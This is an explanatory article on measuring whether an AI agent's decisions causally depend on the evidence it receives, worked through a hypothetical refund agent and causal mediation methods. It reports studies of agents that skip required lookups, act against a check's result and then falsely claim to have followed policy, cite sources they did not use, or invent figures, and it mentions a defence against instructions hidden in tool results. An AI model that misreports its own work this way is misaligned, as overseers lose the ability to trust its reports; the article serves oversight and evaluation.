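# Testing whether an AI system's outputs depend on the evidence it was given

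## What it means for an output to depend on evidence

Many AI systems answer questions about material supplied for a particular case, such as a photograph, a document retrieved by a search engine, or a database row. These systems also have a lot of information from training, and the wording of a question often suggests the likely answer. A correct answer can therefore come from the material or from elsewhere, and the answer alone does not show which. In a dependence test, the tester changes the material, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the output changes.

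Suppose an online shop uses a language model to approve or reject refund claims. The model works as an agent, which means it can call tools (software functions such as a database query) as well as write text. A customer writes that a parcel never arrived. The agent calls the shop's delivery tool with the order number, and the tool returns a record that reads "lost in transit". The agent correctly approves the claim.

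The agent could have reached that approval in at least three ways. It may have approved because of the record's contents. It may have approved because most complaints of this kind in its training data were genuine and this one uses the same phrases, in which case it would have approved with no record at all. Or it may have approved because it had looked up the record. If most of the training examples followed the pattern "check the record, then approve", doing the lookup raises the chance of approval whatever the tool returns.

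*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured something very like the effect of the bare lookup in models that zoom into parts of an image before answering. Each zoom's score was how far it widened the gap in probability between the correct option and the strongest wrong one. For a model called DeepEyes, the crop the model requested widened the gap by 0.412 on average. A crop from elsewhere in the same image widened it by 0.359, so most of the benefit did not depend on the requested content. For another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.200 and 0.001, so almost none of the benefit came from the bare call.

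### Evidence, prior, dependence and support

*Evidence* is information the system receives for the case at hand, such as an image, a retrieved document or a tool result. The *prior* is the answer the system would give without the evidence, based on its training and the wording of the question. An output *depends* on the evidence if changing the evidence, and nothing else, would change the output or its probability. Evidence *supports* an output if it gives reason to accept the output, whether or not the system used it.

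Dependence comes in degrees. Changing a record might only lower the chance of approval from 95% to 60%. Dependence also varies with the alternative used for comparison. For example, an agent might approve when the record reads "lost" or is blank, but reject when it reads "delivered". Its approval in the "lost" case then depends on the record when compared with "delivered", but not when compared with a blank record, so a claim of dependence is incomplete unless it names the alternative.

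Support is a relation between the evidence and the output, and a reader can check it without access to the system. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls sources that back a statement corroborative, and notes that they would still back it if a different model had produced the same words. It calls sources that helped to produce the statement contributive; in that paper, these are training documents. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) applied the distinction in *ContextCite* to documents that a model receives with the question. Their example is a model that misreads a fact in an article and writes something false. Nothing in the article supports the statement, but the statement depends on the misread passage. The refund agent would make the same kind of error if it read "delivery attempted" as "delivered" and rejected the claim.

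Philosophers have long made a similar distinction between having a good reason for a belief and holding the belief for that reason. Most of them analyse the second relation as a kind of causation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, but something can cause a belief without being a reason for it. In Alvin Plantinga's example, someone is startled to see Sylvia, spills hot tea, and comes to believe that their leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia caused that belief but doesn't support it. A replacement record can likewise change the refund decision by accident, for example because its odd formatting confuses the agent. The decision then depends causally on the record, but not in the way an overseer hopes to find.

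### Accuracy, citations and explanations

An output can be correct without depending on the evidence. For example, an agent that approves every complaint is right about every genuine one. An output can also depend on the evidence and be wrong, as when an agent follows a mistaken record and rejects an honest customer. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) studied agents that skip a required check but still reach the correct outcome. *PolicyGuide* (2026) found that, in retail tasks a baseline agent had passed, 47.6% of the agent's successful state-changing calls lacked at least one earlier lookup that the shop's policy required, so those calls could not have depended on the missing lookup's result.

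Checking the transcript for the right lookup closes part of this gap. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on that principle in *From Evidence to Action*. In one of their examples, also a refund, an agent reads $49.99 from charge C1 and then refunds charge C2, which is also for $49.99. The amount is correct, but the agent never established it for C2, so the benchmark counts the refund as unsupported. This is a strict test of support but not a test of dependence, because an agent can fetch the right record and still approve the refund from its prior. Lin and colleagues state explicitly that neither the observations nor the transcript establish what the model internally relied on.

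Citations have the same weakness. An agent can approve based on its prior and then cite the "lost in transit" record, which does support the approval. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) therefore calls a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. The paper's example is a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then attaches a matching document. Its output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the document.

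A language model can easily write the explanation "I checked the delivery record and it confirms the loss", whatever the record shows. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work under a long policy document, found that some agents ran a required check and then acted against its result. Nearly every failed run ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had violated.

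### Setting the record and observing it

The refund case has four parts, and the arrows below mark where one part can directly influence another.

```
question ──> tool call ──> tool result ──> answer
   │             │                          ▲  ▲
   │             └──────────────────────────┘  │
   └───────────────────────────────────────────┘
```

The chain along the top is the route through the record. The long arrow from question to answer is the prior, and the arrow that runs from the tool call to the answer without touching the result is the route through the bare lookup. Wang and colleagues use essentially this graph for their image tools. In symbols, with $Q$ for the question, $T$ for the call, $R$ for the result, $Y$ for the answer and $D$ for the shop's database,

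$$T = f(Q), \qquad R = E(T, D), \qquad Y = g(Q, T, R),$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the model (plus some randomness, since models usually sample their words) and $E$ is the delivery tool.

In ordinary logs, an agent's decisions can match the records perfectly even if the records have no influence on them. Suppose the records are accurate, customers mention frozen tracking exactly when the parcel is lost, and the agent approves when the complaint mentions frozen tracking and rejects otherwise. Then $P(Y = \text{approve} \mid R = \text{lost})$ is 1 and $P(Y = \text{approve} \mid R = \text{delivered})$ is 0 in the logs, just as they would be if the agent decided by reading the records.

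Setting the record to a chosen value exposes this. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes an intervention as replacing the equation that normally determines a variable with a constant, which removes every arrow into that variable on the graph. Interventions are written with Judea Pearl's do-operator. Under $do(R = \text{delivered})$, the tester overwrites the returned record and leaves the complaint and the call unchanged. If half of all complaints mention frozen tracking, the agent in the example approves the same half under both $do(R = \text{lost})$ and $do(R = \text{delivered})$. The difference is zero, which is correct because the record doesn't affect the agent's decisions.

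For a single claim, $Y(\text{lost})$ denotes the answer that the agent would give if the record read "lost", and $Y(\text{delivered})$ denotes the answer that it would give if the record read "delivered". These are the claim's two potential outputs, and the effect of the record on the claim is the contrast between them. One run shows only one of the two. Medical researchers can never observe both outcomes for the same patient, because they cannot give a drug and withhold it at the same moment, so they compare averages over groups. A software tester, however, can restore the conversation to the moment before the record arrived and run it again with a different record, although random sampling means that two runs may differ even when the record does not.

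Three imaginary agents show what each run can and cannot separate.

| What the tester arranges | Record-reading agent | Prior-driven agent | Call-driven agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup returns "lost" | approves | approves | approves |
| Lookup returns "delivered" | rejects | approves | approves |
| No lookup takes place | holds the claim | approves | holds the claim |

In the ordinary run, the lookup returns "lost" and the two agents can't be told apart. Blocking the lookup changes the outputs of both the call-driven agent and the record-reading agent, so establishing that the record's content matters requires swapping the record. *TACO* (2026), a method that gives agents credit for useful tool calls during training, compares an answer taken before the tool is used with one taken after. The paper states that the difference measures the whole tool branch, not the returned observation alone.

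Sometimes the output is nearly fixed before the result arrives. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) probed the beliefs of agents in a simulated household before an action, after the action but before its result, and after the result. The agents formed a strong, wrong belief after acting but before seeing the result, and the result then barely changed it. The study selected 100 cases in which an agent had neglected an observation, so it doesn't show how common this is.

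### Why overseers care

Training does not reliably produce systems that use the evidence they are given. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that a model that ignores its input image does almost as well on the standard training loss as one that uses it. Across the paper's ten domains, the image raised accuracy by between 0.012 and 0.773.

Suppose that 95 of every 100 non-delivery claims are genuine. The prior-driven agent approves every claim, so it scores 95% but misses all the false ones, even though the shop uses the lookup to catch them. If fraudsters discover the shop and half of the claims become false, accuracy drops to 50%, but the transcripts look the same as before, each showing a lookup followed by an approval. Silent failures like this are common in related work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) classed 78% of the observed failures on a set of airline-service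 tasks as silent, meaning that the final database had a wrong entry but the transcript showed the operator no sign of a problem.

A system may also act or answer when an input is missing. Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 tasks and ran three agents on them. The agents became 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to take the action, so the records did affect their behavior, but they still took it in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that image models will describe pictures that nobody attached, so a failed upload can go unnoticed.

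In a subtler case, a query to a commercial data service fails but returns something that looks like a result. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, searched one such service for people with the seniority "vp" and got 28,417 records, but a search for "vice_president" returned zero, with no error. (All of the authors list an affiliation with the company whose platform carried the calls.) Agents noticed failures like this 12% of the time. In 41% of cases they told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. Only the invented figures are clearly answers without evidence. The false "none exist" answers came from agents that treated an empty result as accurate, so more dependence on the evidence is not always better.

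### The steps of a test

1. **Choose the effect.** The shop may want to know whether the record's content matters or whether having the lookup matters. The call-driven agent fails the first test and passes the second.
2. **Check the assumptions.** If the order history in the agent's instructions also shows the parcel's status, overwriting the tool result creates a contradiction, and the agent may be reacting to that.
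3. **Design the replacement.** "Delivered, signed for at the door", a blank record and another customer's record are different alternatives, and an agent can respond to one and not to another.
4. **Plan the runs.** The tester decides which claims to use and how often to repeat each one, because a single changed answer may be nothing more than random sampling.
5. **Run it.** The tester stops the conversation where the tool result comes in, inserts the original record in some runs and the replacement in others, and lets the agent finish.
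6. **Interpret the result.** An approval that reliably becomes a rejection shows that the decision depended on the record, for that claim and that replacement. An approval that stays put is harder to read. The agent may have disregarded the record, or it may have noticed that the new one looked wrong.

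## Choosing which causal effect to measure

The shop's engineers run the refund agent on many old claims whose true outcomes they know. The agent decides 60% of the claims correctly without the lookup and 80% with it. (All figures for the refund agent are hypothetical.) The lookup is worth having, but the 20-point gain could come from what the records contain, from the act of looking them up, or from both.

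Turning the lookup on and off can't separate the effect of making the call from the effect of the record it returns, however many claims the engineers use. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) proved the same thing for medical exposures. Even if researchers randomize an exposure and observe every patient both with and without it, they need special assumptions to separate its direct effect from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable. The tester has to control the record as well as the call, which takes two more sets of runs. In one, the agent makes the lookup but the tool returns an irrelevant record. In the other, the agent makes no lookup and the tester pastes the real record into the prompt.

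| Accuracy | No lookup | Lookup |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant record | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Real record | 0.76 | 0.80 |

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let $t = 1$ if the agent makes the lookup and $t = 0$ if it doesn't, and let $r$ be the record the agent has. $Y(t, r)$ is 1 if the agent would then decide the claim correctly and 0 otherwise. $R(t)$ is the record the agent would have under $t$, so $R(1)$ is the real record and $R(0)$ means the agent has no relevant record. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over claims.

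The *total effect* compares the agent with and without the lookup, and lets the record come and go with it:

$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1, R(1))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0, R(0))] = 0.80 - 0.60 = 0.20.$$

A shop that is deciding whether to keep paying for the delivery tool needs this number and no other.

A direct effect is the effect of the call when the record "stays the same", and that phrase has several meanings. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, trace three of them to the early papers of Robins, an epidemiologist. In the *controlled direct effect*, the tester sets the record to one value in both runs:

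$$\text{CDE}(r) = \mathbb{E}[Y(1, r)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0, r)].$$

Each value of the record has its own controlled direct effect. When both runs use the real record, the effect is 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04. A shop that wanted to drop the tool call and paste every record into the prompt would care about this effect, because the change would lower its accuracy by four percentage points.

The *natural direct effect* leaves each claim with whatever record it would have had without the lookup:

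$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1, R(0))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0, R(0))] = 0.68 - 0.60 = 0.08.$$

Robins and Greenland called this quantity the pure direct effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, called it the natural direct effect, the name most later work uses. For the refund agent, it is the call effect, the gain from a lookup that brings back nothing useful. An overseer who suspects that an agent approves claims merely because it has looked something up should measure this effect.

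The natural direct effect can be zero even when the controlled direct effect is not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because the comparison holds aspirin at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is zero. It does have a controlled direct effect if the researcher supplies aspirin in both conditions. Similarly, if an agent relies on a record only when it has fetched the record itself, its call effect would be zero with an irrelevant record and possibly large with the real one.

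Robins also considered comparing only cases in which the intermediate variable would have the same value regardless of the treatment. There are no such cases for lookups, because every lookup adds a record that would otherwise be missing. The comparison is more useful when a tester rewords the customer's complaint and the agent still fetches the same record for many claims. Any change in the decisions on those claims came from the wording, not from a different record.

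To find the *natural indirect effect*, the tester leaves out the call and supplies the record that the call would have fetched:

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(0, R(1))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0, R(0))] = 0.76 - 0.60 = 0.16.$$

This is the relevant figure for a shop that has no lookup tool and wants to know how the records would affect its agent. The indirect effect has no controlled version because, as Pearl explains, holding variables constant can block the path through the record but not the direct arrow from the call to the answer.

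Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine, and Naimi et al. (2014) review the long technical dispute over how to interpret them. To find the natural indirect effect for Pearl's patient, researchers would have to withhold the drug and give the patient as much aspirin as the patient would have taken with the drug, which they could learn only by giving the drug. Robins and Greenland imagined returning each subject to an earlier state and starting again. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, point out that this is usually impossible, for example when the outcome is death. A software tester can rewind a run, so measuring the natural indirect effect only requires copying the record from one run and pasting it into a new run on the same claim.

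Robins and Richardson also discuss an example, based on Pearl's, that needs no rewinding. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins in cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. The rate of heart attacks among smokers of nicotine-free cigarettes would then show the effect of smoking through routes other than blood pressure. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of this kind, in which future randomized trials can test claims about mediation. Changing only the call or only the result of a lookup is even easier than removing the nicotine from a cigarette, because the call and the result are separate pieces of text.

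### Why the parts may not add up

The natural direct effect of 0.08 and the natural indirect effect of 0.16 sum to 0.24, although the total is only 0.20. Pearl shows that the two parts sum to the total in linear models, but the refund agent isn't linear. The call is worth 0.08 without the real record and only 0.04 with it. The interaction between the call and the record is

$$0.80 - 0.68 - 0.76 + 0.60 = -0.04,$$

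and adding it to 0.24 gives 0.20. A negative interaction would arise if, for example, the lookup and the record both made the agent more careful about the same claims.

Robins and Greenland defined a second indirect effect, which does fit with the natural direct effect. In their *total indirect effect*, the call takes place in both runs and only the record changes:

$$\text{TIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1, R(1))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(1, R(0))] = 0.80 - 0.68 = 0.12.$$

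The two effects, 0.08 and 0.12, add up to the total gain of 0.20. This works for any agent, because the intermediate value, here 0.68, is added once and subtracted once. Adding the call first and the record second attributes 40% of the gain to the call and 60% to the record. Adding the record first gives 0.16 + 0.04 and attributes 80% to the record, which is an equally correct account of the same four numbers.

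For an audit of a working agent, 0.12 is usually the right figure to report. The deployed agent makes the lookup, so the test should keep the lookup and change only what it returns. The 0.16 describes an arrangement that the shop doesn't use. Wang and colleagues' Visual Evidence Gain, a score for single image crops, also keeps the call the same in both runs. They describe it as an estimate of the natural indirect effect, but when the baseline is no call at all, it corresponds to the 0.12.

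### The split depends on the replacement

The 0.68 came from runs in which the tool returned an irrelevant record. Suppose that the tester has it return an empty reply instead, and accuracy drops to 0.50. This could happen if the agent took an empty reply as proof that the order didn't exist and rejected honest customers. The split becomes

$$\underbrace{(0.50 - 0.60)}_{\text{call: } -0.10} + \underbrace{(0.80 - 0.50)}_{\text{record: } 0.30} = 0.20.$$

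The total and the agent are unchanged, but the record's share has grown from 0.12 to 0.30 and the call now seems to do harm. The interaction has also changed sign, from −0.04 to 0.14.

Both splits are valid. The real record is worth 0.12 more than an irrelevant one and 0.30 more than an empty reply. No replacement is perfectly neutral, because a lookup has to return something, even if only an error. The "call effect" therefore always includes the replacement text's effect on the agent. The −0.10 is not evidence that making calls damages this agent's judgement, because the damage comes from the empty replies.

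A tester might also draw a different irrelevant record for each run from a pool of other customers' orders. The result is then an average over the pool. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) covers this case with direct effects in which the intermediate variable is drawn from a chosen distribution instead of fixed at one value. The choice of pool is part of the effect's definition. If most of the records in it read "delivered", the comparison is close to a test of "lost" against "delivered".

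### Routes through later steps

In a longer task the record also influences what the agent does next. Suppose the agent asks for the courier's doorstep photo when the record reads "delivered" but not when it reads "lost". The record can then affect the decision directly, and it can also affect the decision by prompting a request for the photo. If $W(r)$ stands for whatever the later steps bring in when the record is $r$, the direct part of a change from "lost" to "delivered" is

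$$\mathbb{E}[Y(\text{delivered}, W(\text{lost}))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(\text{lost}, W(\text{lost}))],$$

where $Y$ now depends on the record and the later material, with the lookup made in every run. The tester changes the record but keeps the rest of the file as it would have been under "lost", so no photo appears.

With one later step, this is the natural direct effect of the record. If there are several, the tester can let the change travel along only some routes, which gives a *path-specific effect*. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) defines it by marking certain arrows on the causal graph as blocked. A blocked arrow passes on the value its source would have had without the change.

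Their example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and severe headaches, for which patients then take antibiotics and painkillers. The effect of AZT apart from its side effects is a natural direct effect, and the effect of the side effects alone is a natural indirect effect. But a doctor might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as often as they would have without AZT. Answering this means blocking the arrow from antibiotics to survival and leaving all the others open, which neither of the natural effects does. (No experiment on patients can measure this particular effect, as Avin and colleagues prove.)

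Agent tests can go wrong by mixing such routes. Wang and colleagues replaced every crop that a model called Mini-o3 requested with a crop from elsewhere in the image, then let the model continue without restriction. Its accuracy on a visual search benchmark fell from 87.8% to 23.6%. This 64-point fall is the total effect of bad crops, including wasted calls as well as lost information, so it doesn't by itself show that the model relied on the crops for most of its correct answers. In 84.8% of the runs, the model hit the limit on tool calls, often because it identified the crop as wrong and requested another. Forcing an answer at the limit restored only part of the lost accuracy.

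### Averages and single cases

Suppose real records correct the agent's decision in 30% of claims, make it wrong in another 30% (perhaps because the agent misreads "delivery attempted") and make no difference in the other 40%. The average effect on accuracy is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, but the flip rate is 60%. An overseer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the agent ignores its records, even though the records change most of its decisions.

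Courts face a version of this problem. In an example from *Mediated probabilities of causation* (Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky, 2024), an average effect can show that a herbicide causes cancer in a population, but not how likely it is that the herbicide caused one person's cancer. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, Robins's interest in causation began with compensation hearings, where lawyers asked whether workplace chemicals had "more probable than not" caused a worker's death.

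Averages do limit what the case-level figures can be. Tian and Pearl (2013, originally 2000) derived the tightest possible limits in *Probabilities of Causation*. For example, the refund agent with the lookup on gets 80% of claims right with real records and 68% with irrelevant ones. The share of claims that the real record corrects, minus the share that it spoils, is therefore 12%. The real record can't correct more than 32% of claims, because the agent gets 32% wrong with an irrelevant one. So it corrects between 12% and 32% of claims and spoils between 0% and 20%, and the flip rate, which is the sum of the two, lies between 12% and 52%.

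If real records never turned a correct decision into a wrong one, the share of decisions they correct would be exactly 12%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It is a poor assumption for language models, which sometimes misread documents. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of the causal graph to narrow the bounds on this share, which could help an overseer who has only separate averages.

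A tester who can rerun the agent can do better by running each claim with both records and counting the decisions that change. Suppose the real record corrects the agent's decision on 20% of claims and makes it wrong on 8%. The flip rate is then 28%, and the average effect is still 12 points. Counting this way assumes that the claim and the record fully determine the decision, so the counts include any flips from random sampling.

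### Necessity and sufficiency

An overseer investigating one approved refund wants to know whether the agent would have approved it without the record, while one buying a system cares more about whether a good record will lead the agent to the right decision on claims it would otherwise get wrong. In *Probabilities of causation*, Pearl calls the first of these the necessity of a cause and the second its sufficiency.

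Write $x$ for the real record and $x'$ for the replacement, and $y$ for a correct decision and $y'$ for a wrong one. $X$ is the record that the agent actually had, and $Y_x$ is the decision it would make with record $x$. The *probability of necessity* is

$$\text{PN} = P(Y_{x'} = y' \mid X = x,\ Y = y).$$

It covers decisions that the agent got right with the real record, and gives the chance that each would have been wrong with the replacement. The *probability of sufficiency* starts from the opposite cases, where the agent had the replacement and decided wrongly, and gives the chance that the real record would have put the decision right:

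$$\text{PS} = P(Y_x = y \mid X = x',\ Y = y').$$

A third quantity, $\text{PNS} = P(Y_x = y,\ Y_{x'} = y')$, is the share of all claims that the agent decides correctly with the real record and wrongly with the replacement. The paired runs put it at 20%. If the tester assigns the records without regard to the claims, then

$$\text{PN} = \frac{0.20}{0.80} = 25\%, \qquad \text{PS} = \frac{0.20}{0.32} = 62.5\%.$$

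Three quarters of the agent's correct decisions would still have been correct with an irrelevant record, but when an irrelevant record would lead to a wrong decision, the real record usually leads to a correct one. Reporting only the 25% probability of necessity would make the agent's decisions seem to barely depend on its evidence. Without paired runs, Tian and Pearl's bounds allow anything from 15% to 40% for necessity and from 37.5% to 100% for sufficiency.

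Pearl's examples show why neither measure is enough alone. A fire would not have broken out without oxygen, but oxygen is a poor explanation of the fire because rooms full of oxygen seldom burn. A shot from 1,000 metres rarely kills anyone, but when one does, the death would not have happened without it, and that matters most when a court assigns blame.

Necessity is low whenever something else would have produced the same answer. If the order history also shows that the parcel was lost, removing the delivery record changes nothing, though the record might have been enough by itself. If $y$ is an approval, the record is never necessary for the prior-driven agent, which approves every claim, and its sufficiency can't be tested because there are no rejections to overturn. To measure sufficiency, a tester therefore needs claims for which the agent's prior gives an answer other than $y$.

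In experiments too, the measured effect can depend on the direction of the change. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models write out an intermediate step, such as a marked-up grading rubric, before a final decision. It then edited that step and asked for the decision again. The models followed an edit more often when it introduced an error into a correct step than when it repaired a faulty one. Testing only with edits that introduce errors may therefore overstate how well the same model would respond to corrections.

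### Choosing the outcome

All of these effects need some measure of the output. Accuracy suits the total effect well, since the shop wants correct decisions, but it becomes ambiguous when the replacement contradicts the truth. If a parcel was lost and the tester changes its record to "delivered", an agent that reads records will reject the claim. That decision counts as a failure if the answer key is based on what happened to the parcel, but as a success if it is based on the changed record.

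Somov and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate step into the decision, so every edit to that step implies one new correct answer. On a fact-checking task, the models' verdicts agreed with their own checklists 72% of the time on average, but agreed both before and after the edit only 49% of the time. On questions about tables, asking models to write a database query before answering raised their accuracy from 41% to 49%, but their answers matched the query both before and after an edit in only 22% of cases. The higher accuracy therefore did not mean that the models reliably based their answers on the query.

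Testers can measure the flip rate, which is how often the answer changes when the evidence does, without an answer key. It counts changes from one wrong answer to another, which accuracy misses, but it doesn't show whether the new answer fits the new evidence. This limitation hardly matters for approve-or-reject decisions, but it matters a lot for questions with many possible answers, because a garbled document can change the answer to something arbitrary.

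Probabilities can reveal effects too small to change the model's answer. Wang and colleagues found that DeepEyes scored 83.3% on the visual search benchmark both with and without its zoom tool, even though zooming widened the gap in probability between the right and wrong options. To measure this gap, they cut the model off partway, added a marker that opens the final answer, and compared the probabilities of the option letters. This method needs access to the model's internal scores, and it measures what the model would answer if it had to stop there, which may differ from its answer after more reasoning. Probabilities also saturate, so an agent that is already 95% sure can gain at most five percentage points. A rise from 95% to 99% looks tiny even though it multiplies the odds by about five.

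For an agent that can spend money, the action it takes should be the main outcome. *HANDBOOK.md* found agents that ran a required check and then acted against its result, so the tester should check whether the refund agent sent the money, not just read its written verdict. However, a single comparison of actions can miss a change in their probability. If a changed record lowers the chance of a refund from 95% to 60%, most single pairs of runs will show no difference. The action also comes at the end of a run, after any later lookups and reasoning, so comparing actions measures the total effect of the change unless the tester holds the steps in between fixed.

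The table below lists questions about the refund agent, with the effect to measure and the runs to use for each. The last three rows use the paired runs.

| Overseer's question | Effect | Contrast | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the lookup worth having? | Total effect | Lookup with real record, minus no lookup | 0.20 |
| Does the bare call change decisions? | Natural direct effect (call effect) | Lookup with irrelevant record, minus no lookup | 0.08 |
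| Does the agent use what the lookup returns? | Total indirect effect | Real record minus irrelevant record, lookup in both | 0.12 |
| Would records help an agent that has no lookup? | Natural indirect effect | Pasted record minus no record, no lookup in either | 0.16 |
| What would the shop lose by pasting records in? | Controlled direct effect at the real record | Lookup minus no lookup, real record in both | 0.04 |
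| Does the record matter apart from the later checks it prompts? | Path-specific effect | One record minus another, later results frozen | needs further runs |
| How many decisions does the record change? | Flip rate | Same claim with each record, counting changes | 28% |
| Would this correct decision have been wrong without the record? | Probability of necessity | Correct decisions, rerun with the replacement | 25% |
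| Would the record correct a decision that is wrong without it? | Probability of sufficiency | Wrong decisions, rerun with the real record | 62.5% |

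## Assumptions that make the measurement valid

An overseer may know exactly which effect to measure but have no way to measure it. Data *identify* an effect if, given the stated assumptions, only one value of the effect fits them. If two agents could produce the same data while depending on their records to different degrees, the data don't identify the dependence, and more data of the same kind won't help. The refund agent's figures came from runs that its engineers arranged, and someone who has only logs of ordinary use can't reproduce those figures.

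### What logs leave open

Suppose the deployed agent decides for itself when to look up a record, and does so mostly on hard claims. The logs of 2,000 claims, half of them easy, might look like this:

| Correct decisions | Lookup | No lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Easy claims | 95 of 100 (95%) | 765 of 900 (85%) |
| Hard claims | 585 of 900 (65%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |
| All claims | 680 of 1,000 (68%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

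Across all claims, accuracy is 12 points lower with a lookup than without one. But the lookup raises accuracy by 10 points on easy claims and 30 on hard ones, and the average of 20 points matches the total effect that the engineers found. The overall comparison in the logs is misleading because difficulty is a *confounder*, a variable that affects both the lookup and the outcome.

The overseer could compare claims of similar difficulty if the logs recorded it, but real logs rarely do. Deciding by coin toss which claims get a lookup works without that record, because hard and easy claims are then equally likely to be chosen.

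The coin toss identifies the total effect but not how it divides between the call and the record. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, proved that ordinary data identify the division under an assumption called *sequential ignorability*. Let $X$ be whatever the logs show about a claim before the lookup, and let $\perp$ mean "is statistically independent of". The assumption begins with the call:

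$$\{Y(t', r),\ R(t)\} \perp T \mid X = x.$$

Among claims that look alike beforehand, whether the agent makes a lookup must be unrelated to how it would decide them and to which records they would have. A coin toss guarantees this. The assumption then makes a similar demand of the record:

$$Y(t', r) \perp R(t) \mid T = t,\ X = x.$$

The record must be as good as randomly assigned among claims that look alike and have the same lookup status. Each value of the record must also occur sometimes with a lookup and sometimes without one.

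The refund logs don't meet that last requirement. A claim made without a lookup never comes with the real record, and a working tool never returns an irrelevant one, so the logs contain no data for estimating the 0.76 or the 0.68, and no statistical adjustment can supply the missing data.

Even when every combination occurs, the assumption about the record is hard to satisfy. In an experiment that Imai and colleagues use as an example, 136 students watched a news story about a Ku Klux Klan rally, framed as a matter of either free speech or public order. The researchers randomized which version each student saw but not the students' concern for public order, and political ideology could affect both that concern and tolerance for the rally. The refund logs have the same problem whenever the wording of a complaint correlates with the contents of its record, as in the frozen-tracking example.

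Randomizing the treatment alone can't test this assumption. In *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) showed that without the assumption, when the mediator and the outcome each have two values, the range of possible indirect effects under this design always includes zero, so researchers can't tell whether the indirect effect is positive or negative.

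### Rerunning the same case

The natural effects contain terms such as $Y(0, R(1))$, the decision the agent would make without a lookup but with the record a lookup would have fetched. This is a *cross-world counterfactual*, because it combines not making the lookup with a consequence of making it. Pearl's aspirin example also contains one, which ordinary experiments on patients can't reveal.

Assigning the mediator at random to separate groups doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half of the parcels were lost and half were delivered, and the agent decides correctly exactly when it sees a claim's own record. If the tester gives every claim a "lost" record, half of the decisions are correct, and the same is true if every claim gets a "delivered" record. Because the averages are equal, the record appears not to matter, even though swapping each claim's own record for the opposite one makes every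 decision wrong. Imai and colleagues constructed a population with this structure to make the same point.

The *crossover design* tests each subject twice. The experimenter applies one treatment, records the mediator's value, and then applies the opposite treatment while setting the mediator to that value. The design works only if the first round does not affect the second, but people may use their first experience as a reference point for the second. A software agent that has been reset to its state before the first round has no memory of it.

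*AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against malicious instructions hidden in tool results, uses reruns of this kind. It replays an agent's next step with either the user's real input or a fixed substitute, and with either the original tool result or a cleaned version. One of the four combinations pairs the substitute input with the result the agent obtained under the real input. In medicine this pairing would be a cross-world counterfactual, but here it can be produced by running the agent again.

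A test that changes a recorded run partway through must first restore the run's exact state. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which one model tries to repair another's failed run in a simulated retail back office. Before each change, the software repeats the recorded actions and checks that every tool result matches the original byte for byte. Restarting could still change the outcome, so the study kept only the 103 of 143 candidate runs that ended the same way in at least four of five reruns.

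Restoration is harder with live services because rerunning a real refund agent could pay the same customer twice. The demonstrations in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), a tool for finding which step caused an agent's failure, therefore use simulated tools. A test with simulated tools applies to the deployed agent only if the agent treats them like the real ones.

### The edit and its surroundings

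A tester who inserts a record by hand assumes that it has the same effect as it would if the tool had supplied it. Imai and colleagues call this assumption *consistency*, and if it doesn't hold, the inserted records provide no information about the effects of real ones. Imai and colleagues describe a study in which magnetic pulses suppressed activity in part of the brain while people decided whether to accept unfair offers of money. Every subject wore the same apparatus, and none knew whether it was active, so wearing it couldn't explain a difference between the active and inactive groups.

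Overwriting a tool message raises fewer doubts than pasting in a record. A pasted record has no tool call behind it, so it has to appear somewhere else, perhaps in the customer's message, where the agent may trust it less. If so, the measured 0.76 would be too low, making the natural indirect effect of 0.16 too small and the controlled direct effect of 0.04 too large. A tester can partly check the edits by putting the original record back through the editing software and seeing whether the decisions match those from untouched runs. This check can't show whether the agent treats a pasted record differently from a fetched one.

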